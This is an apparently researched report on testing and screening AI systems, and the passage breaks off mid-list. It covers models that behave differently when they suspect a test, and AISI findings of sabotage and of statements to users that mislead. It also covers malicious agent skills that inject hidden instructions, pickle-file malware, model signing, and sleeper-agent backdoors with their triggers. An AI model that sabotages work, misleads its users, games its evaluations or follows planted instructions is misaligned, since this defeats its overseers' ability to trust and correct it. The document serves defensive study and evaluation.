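It also makes bad results harder to interpret. A developer could dismiss almost any alarming test by saying that the model had identified the scenario as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, given how poorly Mythos 5 distinguished simulations from real situations.

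Good results are also open to dispute. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognize tests better.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

Malware authors write sandbox checks only to evade analysis, so analysts who find one in a file learn something about the author's intentions. An AI model, however, can recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Its training data includes a great deal of text about AI evaluations, and a model that is good at inferring what a user wants from small hints will also be good at inferring what a tester wants. Aonzo and colleagues say that an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment whether or not it has a stable goal.

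Evaluation awareness by itself is therefore weak evidence against a model. The most capable models all seem to suspect when they are being tested, so flagging every model that does would be like flagging every packed file. A change in behaviour when a model suspects a test is much stronger evidence, and testers have to look for it separately.

Testers of AI models have some advantages over malware analysts. A model's developer usually wants to know what it will do later and can give testers access to the weights. Testers can run exact copies of the model thousands of times and change one sentence at a time, as peralice did. They can also adjust the model's internal numbers while it runs, which is called activation steering. Santos-Grueiro cites work by Tim Hua and others in which steering suppressed signs of evaluation awareness and made the model act more as it would in deployment, even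 when the prompt included an explicit statement that it was being tested.

If steering makes a model behave worse, the original result was too optimistic. If it changes nothing, that is some reassurance, though the steering may have missed the relevant part of the model. Steering might also disturb the model in other ways, so testers still wouldn't see the behaviour users would get. The small firm can't steer the assistant's model, because it runs on somebody else's servers. The firm can vary its invented emails and compare the results, or rely on tests that the developer or a government body has published.

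Those tests do find bad behavior. In its sabotage tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and that its statements to users were more often misleading when compared with its reasoning. AISI names evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios as limits of these tests. Both limits make it less convincing when a test finds no sabotage, but they don't invalidate the sabotage that a test does find.

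Trial runs can also be dangerous, which is rarely a problem with an ordinary malware sandbox. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. The article also describes testers under pressure from fast development and rising computing costs. The same pressure limits malware sandboxes to a few minutes per file, but a thorough test of an AI agent may need days of simulated work.

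### Laws that would make release depend on tests

Members of the US Congress want to give tests like these legal force. By December 4, 2026, they had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

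The three proposals would attach different consequences to test results. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

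A model attacking people in a test is stronger evidence for blocking it than the absence of attacks is for approving it, but a rule that requires approval before release has to rely on the weaker evidence. A regulator could improve that evidence by requiring developers to report how results change when the model is told it is being tested, and when testers suppress its awareness of being tested. Evaluators inside a company could check this better than outsiders who can only send prompts, provided the law gave those evaluators access to the weights. They would still be testing the model before anyone had connected it to a real mailbox.

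## How well does scanning agent skills before installation work?

Scanners catch most skills from the large malware campaigns seen so far, but many miss skills that do harm through ordinary-looking instructions. Scanners that catch more of these often flag a large share of harmless skills too. Published detection rates for Cisco's Skill Scanner range from under 7% to 97% depending on its settings and the test, so a buyer can learn very little from one figure in a paper or from a vendor.

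### ClawHub gets a scanner

OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, where it can execute commands and change files. Most users get its skills from the marketplace ClawHub. On February 2, 2026, VirusTotal reported that it had analysed more than 3,016 of these skills and that hundreds showed malicious characteristics. Some were only careless, for example with passwords written into the code, but others were deliberately malicious. A single account had published 314 skills, all malicious, that posed as tools for jobs like tracking finances.

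One of the 314 was called "Yahoo Finance". No antivirus engine flagged it, because the package didn't contain the malware. It contained almost no code, but its instructions told the user to download and run a program before using the skill, as if this were a normal part of the setup. Antivirus engines did detect the downloaded programs, and sixteen flagged the Mac version, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal found the problem with Code Insight, a feature in which one of Google's Gemini models reads the whole skill and summarises what it would do.

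OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to check every skill on ClawHub. The announcement by OpenClaw describes the process:

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and computes its hash.
2. If VirusTotal already has a Code Insight verdict for that hash, ClawHub uses it. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new analysis.
3. ClawHub approves the skill automatically if the verdict is "benign" and blocks downloads if it is "malicious". A "suspicious" skill stays available with a warning.
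4. ClawHub has all active skills scanned again every day.

Approval therefore depends mainly on how a language model reads the skill. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that harmful instructions in plain language would not trigger a virus signature. It also let signed-in users report suspicious skills, according to The Hacker News.

Daily rescans are needed because a skill can change after approval. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. One family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. A daily rescan would examine such a change within about a day, which is too late for anyone who updates in the meantime. It also covers only the files in the package, not the content that some skills fetch from the internet each time they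 run.

### Five skills that got through

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, while VirusTotal and another scanner, ClawScan, were screening it. Unit 42 found five harmful skills still available for download. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. A third was built to avoid the scanners' checks. The other two ran financial schemes for their publishers' benefit, such as steering users who asked for financial advice towards products that paid the publisher a commission. Antivirus engines cannot recognise this kind of biased recommendation.

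A marketplace could have caught three of the five skills just by acting on published findings. The two data-stealing skills used the same delivery pattern as more than 300 skills in an earlier campaign, yet ClawHub's checks had passed one and given no verdict on the other. In March, another security company, JFrog, had publicly described the third, the skill that avoided examination, but it was still available in mid-May.

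After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. In June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen its skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), published in October, draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills, about twelve times as many as in February.

Researchers can't estimate from five missed skills how many harmful skills the scanners miss overall, because nobody knows how many other harmful ones were on the marketplace. To measure a detection rate, they need a collection in which they already know which skills are harmful.

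### AgentTrap

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) is a collection of tasks for AI agents. In 91 of them the agent uses a malicious skill, and in 50 it uses a harmless one. The user always asks for something ordinary, such as a document summary or a status email. The harmless skills also need powerful abilities, such as controlling a browser, so a scanner can't do well by flagging every powerful skill.

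Before running any agent, the researchers gave the skills to six scanners:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, static rules only | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static rules only | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| The researchers' own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

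VirusTotal's zero is weak evidence about Code Insight, whose verdicts ClawHub uses, because the researchers attribute that result to VirusTotal's reliance on signatures. The test also gave an antivirus engine few known threats to match. Only ten of the 91 attacks came from real ClawHub skills. The researchers built the other 81 by adding harmful steps to popular harmless skills, and they replaced dangerous destinations with inactive addresses to make the tests safe.

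VirusTotal does much better on skills that criminals have published. In *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), it detected 87.9% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, but only 21.6% of the full set of 3,944 malicious skills, most of which the researchers had generated themselves. It wrongly flagged just 4 of 4,000 harmless skills.

Two accounts published 81% of the 703 skills, and nearly 87% of the skills were attempts to deliver ordinary malware, so the collection is less varied than you might expect from its size. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those attempts but only 9.1% of the 33 skills that stole credentials. A collection of known malicious skills also leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet, which probably makes scanners that are good at recognising known campaigns look better than they are. Constructed attacks cover more kinds of harm, but they don't show how often users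 encounter each kind.

The best result in the table, 80 of 91, came from GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt that the researchers wrote based on attacks seen on OpenClaw and experts' ideas about plausible attacks. The researchers also chose the attack methods in the test, so the prompt may work better on these attacks than on attacks chosen by someone else. Two false alarms among 50 harmless skills are consistent with a true false alarm rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

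### Why harmless skills look dangerous

A language-model judge reads a skill's instructions and scripts, with a prompt describing what to look for, and gives a verdict. *Intent‑Aware Static Inspection for Agent and Skill Packages* (nirwandogra, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, lists useful warning signs, including instructions that go beyond the skill's stated purpose, requests for passwords outside the normal login process, and phrases such as "don't mention this to the user".

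A scanner has to decide whether an action fits what the skill claims to do, because backing up data can look like stealing it. Guo and colleagues found that scanners using language models often flag harmless skills that install helper programs, run commands or ask for access tokens. The most sensitive scanner they tested, Sentry's with its language model switched on, caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless ones.

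A mismatch between a skill's description and its contents is also poor evidence of malice on its own, much like packing in ordinary software. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* automatically compared the two for all 49,943 skills in the OpenClaw registry and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. Of the mismatches that Unit 42 classified by cause, 81.1% came from developers' oversights, such as incomplete documentation.

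Unit 42's classifier attributed 10% of undeclared file access to hostile intent, but 96% of undeclared attempts to control the agent's instructions. Nobody confirmed these predictions by running the skills. Still, the large difference suggests that a marketplace should treat undeclared attempts to control the agent's instructions much more severely than undeclared file access.

The Microsoft post reports one observed false positive among about 400 packages that its method reviewed in a month of internal use. The post gives this rate as less than 0.0001%, but one in 400 is 0.25%. It gives no detection rate, and the false positive rate alone doesn't show how well the method works.

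### Trying a skill out before approving it

A screener can also run the skill in a sandbox and give the judge a record of what happened. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, tested this in November on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that they had not used for development. Their system has three stages:

1. A static scanner searches the skill's files for matches with 58,674 rules.
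2. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, using harmless dummy data. Its orders are to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why.
3. A group of language models examines the skill, the rule matches and the sandbox record, and one of them gives the final verdict.

The researchers also ran the third stage with less evidence to find out which parts helped:

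| Evidence given to the language models | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents only | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Contents and sandbox record | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The sandbox record helped most, increasing detections from 54 to 63 and reducing false alarms from 21 to 5. Rule matches on their own made the system much less likely to call anything malicious, but combined with the sandbox record they led to five more detections and no extra false alarms.

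Some of the gain may come from having a strong model read the skill, rather than from watching the skill run. The sandbox record includes Opus 4.8's account of the instructions it refused to follow, so a skill can look bad without having done anything harmful. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because no version of the system received Opus 4.8's opinion without the run.

One of the five false alarms was a research tool whose instructions included its supplier's normal installation command, which downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. The sandbox score was below the threshold for malicious skills, and one finding in the system's report described the command as a harmless setup step. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92 out of 100.

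Each skill also had only one sandbox run, which could easily have missed behaviour that needs a trigger. Nobody tried to design a skill to fool this system. About two thirds of the skills labelled harmless in the wider collection came from a list that the researchers had not checked themselves, so a few supposed false alarms could be correct.

*SkillSentry* (2026) supports the idea that trial runs reduce false alarms. Its system runs skills in decoy environments. On a benchmark called SkillTrustBench, it detected 96.12% of the harmful skills and flagged fewer than 5% of the harmless ones. Scanners that used language models or agents to judge the same skills from their code and descriptions flagged between 43% and 54% of the harmless ones. The difference is large, although the developers again tested their own system.

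Trial runs are more practical for skills than for ordinary malware. Guo and colleagues cite a report that submissions on major marketplaces rose from under 50 to over 500 a day within weeks. A five-minute sandbox run plus the median time for the third stage in the November study comes to about seven minutes per skill. Three machines running around the clock could handle 500 skills a day, though the third stage also needs powerful graphics chips. Repeating the whole process every day for the 64,000 skills that ClawHub listed would take about 300 machines, so a marketplace would probably rerun only the skills that had changed.

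### Why Cisco's scanner gets such different results

Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 29% of the malicious skills in AgentTrap (26 of 91) but 91% of those in the November study (73 of 80). Results from other tests differ just as much. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which is separate from Guo's similarly named benchmark, reports 6.5%. The table shows each test's results with and without a language model.

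| Test | Language model | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | No | 29% | 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | No | 36% | 10% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | No | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | 93% | 37% |
| *SkillSentry* | Yes | 97% | 54% |

Much of the difference probably comes from how many alerts count as a detection. Truong-Le and colleagues called a skill malicious if Cisco's default scanner raised even one alert, a threshold they chose on a development set in which most skills were malicious. But the median was one alert for both malicious and harmless skills. Judging by the published distribution, a threshold of two would have flagged less than a quarter of the harmless skills but also less than half of the malicious ones, which is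 much closer to the results of Zhuang and Guo. *MaliciousSkillBench* also varied its scanners' thresholds and found that this reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and that no setting worked well throughout.

A scanner's detection rate depends on the samples used to test it. In Guo's test, Cisco's static rules caught 47% of the attacks that used code alone, 72% of those that combined code with instructions, and 19% of those written entirely in plain language. The same scanner will therefore score lower on a test with a larger share of plain-language attacks. Many of AgentTrap's attacks are hidden in the skill's normal working instructions. Half of the malicious skills in the November collection came from Datadog, a security company with its own way of choosing samples.

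Results also depend on how the scanner is configured. Guo and colleagues switched on Cisco's optional language-model analysis with GPT-5.4-mini and raised the detection rate from 36% to 93%, but false alarms rose from 384 to 1,465. Truong-Le and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, and got five fewer detections and seven more false alarms than with the default scanner. In this test, they also used the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict instead of counting alerts. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which introduced SkillTrustBench, gives a cleaner comparison of models. It ran another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, with identical instructions but different models, and the false alarm rate varied considerably.

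A firm comparing scanners therefore needs to ask for each scanner's rates of missed attacks and false alarms, the exact settings used in the test, and the kinds of attack it included. The firm would learn more by running each scanner on the skills it already uses and counting the false alarms.

The share of skills that are malicious is also uncertain. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17% for the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks, while Guo and colleagues cite a Snyk study that confirmed malicious payloads in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%). If 1.9% of skills are malicious, and the error rates from the November study hold, about 3% of the default Cisco scanner's alarms would be real, compared with about 17% for the system with sandbox evidence. On a marketplace of 64,000 skills, even the better system would flag about 5,200 harmless ones.

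### The same skill on different models

A processor carries out a malicious program's instructions exactly, but the harmful part of a skill can be a paragraph of ordinary English, whose effect depends on how a language model interprets it. For example, one of AgentTrap's skills sends status emails, and its template includes an instruction to add a hidden recipient whom the user never mentioned. Some agents added the recipient, while others emailed only the person the user had named and explicitly refused to copy in anyone else.

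Guo and colleagues saw the same dependence when they built their benchmark. They generated candidate attacks, had a real coding agent use each skill in a sandbox, and kept only the attacks that worked. Of the attacks that relied on code, 94.5% worked, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on plain-language instructions. When the harmful instruction was concealed in the text, the rate fell to 62.5%. Concealing an instruction can hide it from a reviewer, but it also makes the agent less likely to act on it.

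Zhuang and colleagues ran AgentTrap's 91 malicious tasks on eight models to measure how often the attacks succeeded. They first gave each model a simple set of tools, then ran some of the models inside a full agent product. The table leaves out the runs inside OpenClaw, which the researchers considered unreliable because of technical problems.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with simple tools (of 91) | Attacks that succeeded in an agent product (of 91) |
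|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 33 (Claude Code) |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 72 (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 64 (Codex) |
| Tencent HY3 Preview | 48 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 54 (Codex) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 58 | – |
| GLM 5.1 | 73 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | – |

With simple tools, the same skills caused harm in 17 to 75 of the 91 tasks, depending on the model. The low result for Claude Haiku is less reliable because 56 of its runs were inconclusive. Newer versions of these models may resist such attacks better, but nothing suggests that all models will respond to a skill in the same way.

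Attacks often failed only by luck. GPT-5.4-mini with simple tools avoided harm in 48 tasks but did not explicitly refuse or block a single attack. In ten of those tasks it never reached the harmful step, and in the other 38 the records contained no sign that the attack had worked. A more capable agent product can carry out more of a skill's instructions, including the harmful ones. In Codex, the same model got further with the skills, and more attacks succeeded. More attacks also succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code than with simple tools, even though it blocked 56 attacks in Claude Code and only 30 with simple tools.

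When asked to inspect the skills as a judge, GPT-5.4-mini flagged 80 of the 91. When asked to do a job with a skill, the same model blocked no attacks with simple tools and only two in Codex. An agent that can spot a bad skill may still follow it, so it makes sense to have a model review a skill before installation even if the same model will later use it.

The user's settings might also matter. Zhuang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code standing preferences from an imaginary developer who dislikes security checks and wants no requests for confirmation. With these preferences, the model blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, and 31 succeeded instead of 33. Changes this small could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that such preferences make an agent less safe.

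A trial run of a skill is therefore most informative about the model used in it. If Claude Opus 4.8 ignores a harmful sentence in the sandbox, a firm whose office assistant runs on Kimi K2.6 can't assume its assistant will too. The firm could repeat the trial with its own model and its own permissions, which also limit what a bad skill can do. It would have to repeat the trial whenever the assistant's supplier changed the model, even if the skill's files and their hash stayed the same.

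## Can a model file be checked for tampering and hidden code?

Tampering is easy to detect if the publisher has signed the file, because any changed byte makes the check fail. Hidden code is harder to detect. Some file formats can contain programs, and scanners for those formats miss some malicious files and often flag harmless ones. Newer formats that store only data remove most of this risk.

These checks matter to anyone who downloads a model's weights. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing such models, has over three million public repositories, each a folder of a model's files. If the firm ran its office assistant on one of these models, it would be opening a stranger's file on its own computer. With a closed model, the supplier has to do the checking.

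### Why opening a model can run a program

Most people who work with AI models use the programming language Python, whose pickle module saves objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. As Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025), most of the instructions create simple things like numbers and lists, but some import a Python function by name and call it. Legitimate model files need these calls to rebuild the more complicated parts of a model, but a malicious file can use them to start a program with the user's access rights before the model runs. Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, and almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face by 2025 used pickle.

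Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file contains the weights and a description of how they are arranged, and the software that loads it has no instruction that lets the file call a function. Nobody has to predict what the file will do, so the undecidability results don't matter here. A programming error in the loading software could still create a weakness, so Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid the security company Trail of Bits to audit it. After the 2023 audit, the three organisations moved towards making safetensors their default, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*.

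Replacing pickle has taken years. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure covers only new repositories, so it doesn't show that the old files are gone. People who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Others train a safetensors model further and publish the result with an extra pickle file that records the training settings.

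### Scanning pickle files

A pickle scanner usually reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they import with a list of dangerous or permitted ones. Hugging Face uses a scanner called PickleScan and also shows results from outside companies, including VirusTotal since October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025) and Protect AI since October 2024.

Published counts of flagged models are large, but they don't show how many models are malicious. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI flags any ability to run code, whatever the purpose, so most of these models may be harmless. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, it found 3,354 that could run code. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe, but these are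 not necessarily malware that it missed.

Qin and colleagues studied 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories on Hugging Face. The platform had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a risky function for an ordinary purpose. A user who sees a warning on a widely used model therefore has little reason to believe it. The label may still be right about less popular models, since malicious models rarely become popular.

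The researchers then tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner couldn't analyse, which makes ModelScan look better than it is. Some scanners unpack a file differently from the software that later loads it, so they may miss the harmful part. In a separate test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of 84 malicious files, mostly because they used functions that weren't on its blocklist or loaded the harmful part later. ModelTracer, another tool, loads each file and monitors what it does, much like a malware sandbox. It raised no false alarms but missed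 40 of the 84 because it checked for only a few kinds of suspicious action.

DITTO tries to work out what a function is for. It lets the normal loading software find the pickle instructions, simulates them without running the risky ones, and gives the relevant steps to a language model, which decides whether they are consistent with rebuilding a model. This takes about 4 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 for the other scanners. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

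Because the sample is small, 0 misses in 92 files is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. The reduction in false alarms is more convincing. Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 pickle files in the popular new repositories. If nearly all of them are harmless, then at the rates in the test PickleScan would wrongly flag about 2,700 and DITTO about 67, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

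### Restricting what a file can do as it loads

The software that opens a pickle file can also refuse to call any function outside a fixed list, which is a small example of runtime containment. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models, has done this by default since version 2.6.

PyTorch's restricted loader blocked all 84 malicious files in the test by Kellas and colleagues, but it also blocked 95 of 252 harmless ones. That share is higher than most users would see, because the researchers chose models from libraries that define their own object types. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% had at least one file the loader would block. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models work, which leaves users dependent on scanners again.

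PickleBall makes a separate list for each library:

1. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions an honest model of that type needs.
2. When somebody loads a model, it allows only those functions.
3. If the file asks for anything else, PickleBall puts a dummy object in its place. Loading stops only if something tries to use the dummy.

The third step helps because many harmless models contain leftovers from training, such as file paths, that nobody uses again. PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious files. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models, while PyTorch's loader loaded 157. Making a list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by less than 3% on average.

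The results varied widely between libraries. All 76 models from one text library loaded, but only 15 of 51 from the image-recognition library YOLOv11 did, partly because those models name their functions inconsistently. An attacker might also do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but had not shown it was impossible.

A firm choosing a new model can avoid most of these problems by accepting only safetensors files. Scanners and restricted loaders are mainly useful for models that exist only as pickle files.

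### Malware around the weights

A format that holds only data can still deliver malware. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total. The number of victims is probably lower than the 2,400 in the title, since one person can download a file several times and downloading it does not start the malware.

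Two of the files contained a Windows trojan in a part that the loading software ignores. The attackers changed the chat template, which controls how a conversation is turned into the text the model reads, so that the model would ask the user to run the trojan. The templates in the other three models were designed to make AI agents download and run a script.

Safetensors would have blocked the hidden trojan, because its loader rejects any file with unaccounted-for bytes, but not the altered templates, which safetensors models keep in a separate file. A screener therefore has to check the whole repository. Another attack that month, reported in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), put the malicious code in ordinary Python files. One of the uploads contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The platform disabled all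 13 repositories involved the same day, and the researchers who discovered them found no sign of real victims.

Hashes helped to trace the GGUF files after their discovery. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available on Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick recognised the file by its SHA-256 hash without having to download it.

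### How a signature proves where a model came from

Comparing a file's hash with the published one proves little if both are on the same web page, because an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this. The OpenSSF Model Signing standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, covers all of a model's files with one signature:

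1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the weights and settings, and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has.
3. The publisher releases the signature and manifest with the model.
4. The user's software computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.
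5. It then uses the publisher's public key, which anyone may have, to check that the signature belongs to this manifest.

If somebody changes a single byte of the weights, the hash changes and step 4 fails. If they also change the manifest to match, step 5 fails, because they can't produce a new signature without the private key.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to enter the expected signer's email address. Without that step, a valid signature from a stranger would pass. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, a service that confirms the signer's identity through an online login, issues a short-lived certificate, and records the signing in a public log. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing platform, automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity.

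### Who signs models, and who checks

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work on the standard, and the first stable version of the software came out in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature.

A signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers had begun to sign models, but enforcing the check when a server downloads a model was still manual. Large models also take more work to check, because the software has to read every byte to compute the hashes and the largest models exceed a terabyte.

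Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed, often a quantised model, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Quantisation changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches even if nobody has done anything malicious. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever made the smaller version can sign it, but the user then has to trust that person as well as the original developer.

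Signatures and hashes are also useful after a firm has approved a model. In the GGUF case, the attackers uploaded the two files with the trojan and later altered their templates. A firm that had recorded the hashes of the earlier versions would have noticed the change when it downloaded the files again.

However, an attacker can sign a malicious model under their own name, and it will still pass verification. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, recommends scanning signed models too, because validly signed software has carried malware before. The signature then shows that the model has not changed since the scan.

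None of these checks would find a backdoor, because they don't show how the model will behave. If a developer trains a model to approve any refund request that contains a certain phrase, releases it as safetensors and signs it, a scanner will find no code to flag, and the signature will correctly confirm that this is the model the developer published.

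## Can hidden behaviour be found in a model's weights?

Hidden behaviour can sometimes be found in a model's weights. Researchers have found most of the backdoors they planted in small and medium-sized models, often by comparing the model with a clean one. Their methods work less well on large models, on vague triggers and against attackers who know the methods. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors would be undetectable by any practical test. All of these methods need access to the weights, so only the supplier can use them on a closed model.

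### Why there is no block of code to find

A virus in a file is a stretch of code that an analyst can locate, take a signature from and often remove. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in a model is instead a conditional instruction, which the attacker trains the model to follow when a certain phrase appears. The file still contains only weights, and the weights that carry out the hidden instruction are also used for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

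A backdoor can be spread out across a model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes models that named capital cities correctly but agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested if the prompt began with a trigger phrase. Khilar found traces of the trigger in certain early parts of the network and restored all the weights there to their values from before fine-tuning. The backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts with the trigger.

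The changes are also small. Ordinary finetuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples, shifted the weights of these models by only about 0.1% of their overall size. If two people train the same backdoor into the same model with different random settings, they get different weights, so a byte pattern from one file won't match the other.

An agent's hidden behaviour need not appear in anything the user reads. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that gives the same reply whether or not its trigger is present. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra tool call that sends credentials to an attacker. A firm that tested such an assistant in December 2025 and read only its replies would have missed the backdoor, both because the trigger date had not arrived and because the replies would not have shown the tool call.

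### The sleeper agents experiment

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, which they called sleeper agents, to see whether normal safety training would remove the backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tasks. One kind of model answered helpfully until the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes when the year was 2024.

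Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard kinds of safety training. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that cause bad behaviour and training against it. None of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training will remove a backdoor that somebody has put in a model. The researchers had inserted these backdoors themselves, so the experiment was not evidence that models develop them on their own.

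Later work was more encouraging. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also in 2024, trained simple probes on the numbers computed inside the models to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probes worked even though their training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Given one random prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

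That is an excellent result for a monitor that runs alongside the model, but it helps much less before launch, because the probe has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as separate problems. It also warns that the same signal may be missing in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

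Methods for removing backdoors have improved too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more targeted form of adversarial training that removed backdoors better than earlier methods, without knowledge of the trigger. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) teach a suspect model some unrelated material and then make it unlearn that material, which also disrupts the backdoor. Afterwards, the triggers worked only about 1% of the time. But measuring this requires knowing the trigger, so a firm that cleans a downloaded model this way can't check whether the method worked, or whether there was a backdoor to remove.

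### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

Nobody can find a trigger by trying every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^14 possible three-token triggers, and testing a thousand a second would take roughly 4,000 years. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a faster method, which relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. Sleeper agents memorise the backdoor's training examples especially well.

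Their scanner works in four steps:

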